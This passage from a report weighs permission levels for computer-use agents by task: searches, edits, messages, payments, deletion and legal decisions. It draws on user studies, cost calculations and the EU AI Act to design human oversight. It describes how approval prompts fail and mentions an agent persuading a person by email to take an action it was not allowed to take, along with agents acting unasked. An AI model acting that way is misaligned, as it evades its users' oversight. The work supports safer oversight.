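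Suggestion-only mode adds the cost *h* of doing the step by hand. The person may also make a new mistake, with probability *q*. If they notice a share *s* of the agent's errors while doing the work, the average cost is *h* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + *qL*.

If the step takes two minutes ($1.50), and the person notices 80% of the agent's errors and makes none of their own, suggestion-only is cheaper than confirmation when the possible loss exceeds about $470. If the person makes two errors per 1,000 actions, that threshold rises to $1,400. At three errors per 1,000, suggestion-only is never cheaper, however large the loss.

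The assumption that a person catches 80% of errors in suggestion-only mode may be far too high. In Skitka's study, students pressed every button themselves and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. If that held for office work, a person acting on an agent's advice would catch fewer errors than the 50% assumed here for a person answering prompts, and would take longer. Suggestion-only is easier to justify when the person knows something the agent doesn't or needs the practice.

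The calculation omits several costs:

- **Wrong refusals.** Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 14% of safe requests when the prompt was most informative. If each refusal wastes a minute, that adds about ten cents per prompt, which doubles the assumed cost.
- **Losses to other people.** A user who counts only their own losses will ask for too few prompts when the agent handles clients' data.
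- **Ruin.** Someone who could not survive a $20,000 loss should pay more than its average cost to avoid it.
- **Repeated errors.** An agent that misreads one supplier's invoices may misread all of them, so the losses arrive together.
- **Waiting.** The agent stops until the person answers, and the cheap seats may sell out meanwhile.
- **Harms without a price.** Embarrassment, lost privacy and fading skills don't convert easily into dollars.

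These gaps make the break-even figures rough, but the figures are still accurate enough to distinguish a $2 mistake from a $2,000 one, and most everyday permission decisions are about as clear-cut.

### Gathering information

Full autonomy suits searches of public websites. The typical failure in these searches is that the agent misses something, like the tuna recipes in the Microsoft study, and a person approving each click or scroll would see almost no sign of it.

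People are likely to mistake the agent's list for a complete one. When a missing item would matter, a minute spent checking the source is more useful than any number of prompts.

Private sources need a different rule because reading them can itself be harmful, and the exposure can't be undone once an agent's operator or an attacker has seen a bank statement. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require. Asking once for each private source, such as an inbox or a bank account, would let users choose which ones the agent reads, without interrupting every search.

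### Reversible edits

Reformatting a report or cropping photos also suits full autonomy, provided the program keeps the earlier version and the user checks the result before that version expires.

Frequent checks bring little benefit in image editing. Zhou and colleagues' scheduled checks shortened image-editing tasks by 7%, compared with 17% for shopping, and that was with a simulated agent that got each editing step wrong 9% of the time. With a more accurate agent, even that saving would probably disappear. Unchecked edits probably do little lasting harm because people can undo them, but the study didn't test this, since it measured only time.

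People may accept an edit because it looks finished. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, who often decided whether to check a result further by seeing whether it visibly worked. That test can miss a wrong total in a spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet still appears to work.

Undo is also useless to someone who doesn't know that anything changed. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students planned a schedule with an agent called OpenClaw, and eight were surprised that it had saved a new file. An agent allowed to edit freely should list every file it created or changed.

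An edit stops being reversible once other people act on it. A wrong price in a shared list may reach customers before anyone restores the old version, so such edits belong in the same category as messages.

### Messages to other people

Sending messages suits confirm-before-act, with the recipient, full text and attachments shown in the confirmation prompt. Users can't reliably take back a sent message, and they bear the embarrassment for words they may not have read.

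People are relatively good at this kind of check. In Yan's experiment, they refused the public post about the user's travels more often than any other unrequested action. However, they were judging a plain sentence about an obviously unwelcome post, and a polite email with one wrong figure would be harder to judge.

A user reviewing an agent's email is most likely to err by reading only the wording. A well-written email can still go to the wrong Sarah, or include an attachment with data the user meant to withhold, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example.

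An agent can send routine replies with fixed wording and a known recipient, such as an acceptance of a colleague's meeting invitation, without asking the user to confirm. A mail program that held the agent's messages in the outbox for ten minutes before sending them would also allow more autonomy, but only for users who check the outbox.

### Payments and bookings

Confirm-before-act is the right default for payments and bookings where the possible loss exceeds a modest threshold. Below that threshold, the agent can have full autonomy, with a cap on the total. The $20 break-even figure is a reasonable starting point for an agent that errs 1% of the time. It refers to the unrecoverable loss, so the agent might book a $300 hotel room with free cancellation without asking, yet need confirmation for a $30 non-refundable ticket.

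Asking people to approve spending often prevents unwanted purchases. In Yan's experiment, 12 of 34 people approved $12 travel insurance that the task didn't call for, and 11 approved a $25 lounge pass, so about two-thirds stopped each purchase.

The approval prompt must show what the website will book. The clinic test in *EnvOS* showed that an agent can act on details that have since changed. In a companion test in which the agent did get a notice of the change, all seven successful runs re-read the page before choosing, and the one failed run did not. The software should therefore copy the date, price and extras from the page at the moment of approval, instead of letting the agent fill them in from memory.

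Even then, people may check the price and miss the date, or approve the flight without noticing the pre-ticked insurance. Free cancellation or a much lower measured error rate would justify fewer prompts. The person should make a large transfer to a new payee by hand, because the loss could run to thousands of dollars and the account number could have come from a fraudulent invoice.

### Deletion and account changes

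Moving a file to a recycle bin is a reversible edit. Permanent deletion needs approval, and the approval prompt should list exactly what the agent will delete. In Yan's experiment, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet even though nothing in the task required it.

An agent's mistakes with files are unusually hard to notice. A wrong email gets a puzzled reply, but people may not notice a missing file until they need it, perhaps at the end of the tax year. A tested backup would reduce the possible loss enough to allow more autonomy.

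People should change passwords, recovery addresses and sharing settings themselves, with the agent only explaining the steps. None of the experiments covered such changes, so this recommendation is a judgement based on the possible loss and the threat of attack. An attacker who controls a recovery address can take over every account connected to it, and people need to make these changes perhaps twice a year, so making them by hand adds very little work.

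### Medical, legal and benefits decisions

When someone is choosing a treatment, signing a settlement or claiming a benefit, mistakes can cause a large loss and are hard to spot, and the right answer depends on the person's life. Suggestion-only is the best starting point for these tasks. The person and the agent can split the work as in the rent claim, with the person answering questions about their own circumstances and wishes before seeing the agent's answer.

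The evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic's analysts mostly sided with an agent that had given its view first, which is a good reason to let the person give theirs first. But no study described here measured outcomes for people who used agents to help with their own medical or legal decisions.

The main risks are anchoring on a plausible answer and never learning about an option the agent left out, such as the carer's supplement.

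Suggestion-only is the wrong choice for parts of the task that the agent does better than the claimant. If the agent calculates average earnings correctly more often than she does, her corrections will mostly introduce errors. Confirm-before-act is also better than suggestion-only for someone who would otherwise give up on the form.

### How firm each verdict is

In this table, "direct evidence" means that researchers observed people supervising an agent, or checking its work, on that kind of task. No study has compared all three levels on the same kind of task, so even the best-supported verdicts rely partly on inference.

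| Task class | Recommended level | Basis | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Full autonomy; ask once per private source | Partly direct | People often miss gaps in finished searches | Prompts for each click would not reveal the gaps |
| Reversible edits | Full autonomy, with undo and a list of changes | Mostly inference | Extra checks saved little time in image editing | Unchecked edits do little lasting harm |
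| Messages to other people | Confirm-before-act | Partly direct | Most people stopped an unwanted public post | People would also catch subtler mistakes |
| Payments and bookings | Confirm-before-act above a set loss | Partly direct | About two-thirds of people stopped small unrequested purchases; agents booked correctly when the live record was on screen | The $20 figure; people would catch a wrong date |
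| Permanent deletion | Confirm-before-act | Partly direct | About two-thirds of people stopped an unneeded deletion | A list of contents would raise that share |
| Account and security changes | Suggestion-only | Inference | None | The whole verdict |
| Medical, legal and benefits decisions | Suggestion-only, with the person answering first | Inference | None on real decisions | Results on anchoring and automation bias carry over |

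### What people choose for themselves

When Yan asked 35 people to write standing rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending money, 31 for sending or publishing, and 29 for deleting. For reading private information, 23 chose "ask" and ten chose "never". These choices match the table on messages, most payments and permanent deletion, but are stricter on small purchases.

Pochampally and colleagues found a sharper contrast between tasks. In their study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

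| Task | Wish for approval | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 2.40 | 3.80 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without showing it to them first. One had explicitly told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for when a person accepts the agent's work but wishes it had not acted without permission.

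Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to others make people want to approve an agent's action more than high stakes do. Choosing the wrong assignment file could hurt a student's grade, yet students felt little need to approve that task. The comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenClaw only identified the file and did not submit it, so the students were comparing an action with advice. They also rated the email as the least successful of the five results, which could explain some of the lost trust, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause. Still, their results show that people want a say before an agent contacts someone in their name.

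How much people want to delegate to AI also varies by area of life. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI. Each person read one task from each of nine areas and said how much of it they would want an AI to do, from none (0) to all (4). The averages ran from 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication down to 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. People were divided on personal finance, where 17% wanted the AI to do everything and 19% wanted it to do nothing.

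The two studies asked different questions, so the high score for communication doesn't necessarily conflict with the students' feelings about email. A person can want an agent to write a whole message and still want to see it before it is sent. One respondent, for example, wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues describe this kind of arrangement as common. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for approval, a choice or the power to override, but the share of people who want these is probably higher because the question didn't prompt people to mention them.

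Few people want to hand over everything without checking. In the video study by Chiatti and colleagues, participants chose full delegation in 12.2% of 392 trials. Even when they reported high trust, they kept some control 79% of the time. But the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, after controlling for trust. The choices were hypothetical, so the rise might reflect boredom as much as growing comfort.

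People's preferences help predict which defaults they will accept, but are a poor guide to where they need protection. The students wanted the least approval for searches and advice, where a missed option or a wrong file leaves no visible trace. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, concern about privacy had no detectable effect on how much people wanted to delegate after controlling for trust and other factors. A product that follows its users' wishes would therefore protect them well against embarrassing emails but poorly against unnoticed omissions and leaks.

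### Published advice and the EU AI Act

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit et al., 2023), which predates most of these agents, gives a large, irreversible financial transaction as an example of a decision that may be too important to delegate. Shavit and colleagues also thought developers should block some actions altogether, make agents stop periodically until a person reauthorises them, and have agents assume that users would prefer not to spend money.

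Shavit and colleagues foresaw that people who must approve many decisions will rush each one, and they asked whether a minimum review time might prevent rubber-stamping. They also left open how the need for approval should depend on an agent's measured reliability. The break-even calculation gives a partial answer, since halving the error rate doubles the loss an error must cause before a prompt is worthwhile. Their list of actions to guard is still sound, but they wrote it in 2023, before it was known how few bad actions people stop when asked for approval.

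European law will require oversight of some AI systems without fixing a level of autonomy. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
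- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

At least two competent people must confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives the 2027 date, which follows a postponement.

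Most personal use of computer-use agents will fall outside these duties. The Act does not require private end-users to carry out oversight, as Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden noted in a 2025 talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). For example, a benefits office that uses AI to assess a rent claim would have duties under the Act, but a person who uses an agent to fill in that claim would not. Employers that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

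Lauber-Rönsberg also asked how to interpret an exemption for systems that only perform a "preparatory task". A broad reading would be a mistake, because an agent that collects and filters documents for an official can determine the outcome by leaving one out, and the official is unlikely to notice.

The provision on automation bias may achieve little if providers comply by just warning overseers about the bias. In Skitka's study, teaching students about it reduced only one of their two kinds of error. Planting errors and checking whether overseers catch them would be a better test of whether oversight is effective.

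### Harmless steps that combine

One objection to any such table is that nobody can classify actions in advance, because harmless steps can combine into something harmful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. OpenAI noted in 2023 that an agent allowed to send emails but not to take some other action could persuade a person by email to take that action.

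The objection is right about clicks, which is why the table classes effects, such as giving up a booking.

The class of an effect can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Sending report.csv to an auditor is a routine message if the agent has seen only summary totals. Once it has opened the raw invoices, any file it sends might contain them. Software can track what the agent has read and tighten permissions during the session. After the agent reads private files or untrusted pages, every message or upload would need approval, and the approval prompt would name the sources it has read.

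Small losses can also add up. If the agent repeats one mistake in forty $5 payments, the user loses $200, even though each payment is below a $20 threshold. A daily limit on total spending catches this, but a per-payment limit does not.

Errors accumulate over long tasks in a similar way. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 8% chance of completing 250 steps without an error. Many of those errors will be harmless or the agent will correct them, but a user who has approved every risky step of a visa application still needs to read the finished form.

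Persuasion is harder to guard against. The user would be asked to approve the agent's email to a colleague, but would have to foresee what the colleague might do after reading it. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study sometimes missed harms that depended on linked steps, even when the prompt stated the combined consequence. Where the possible damage is serious, removing a capability is safer than asking the user to approve each use of it. For example, an agent that only reconciles invoices doesn't need to be able to send email.
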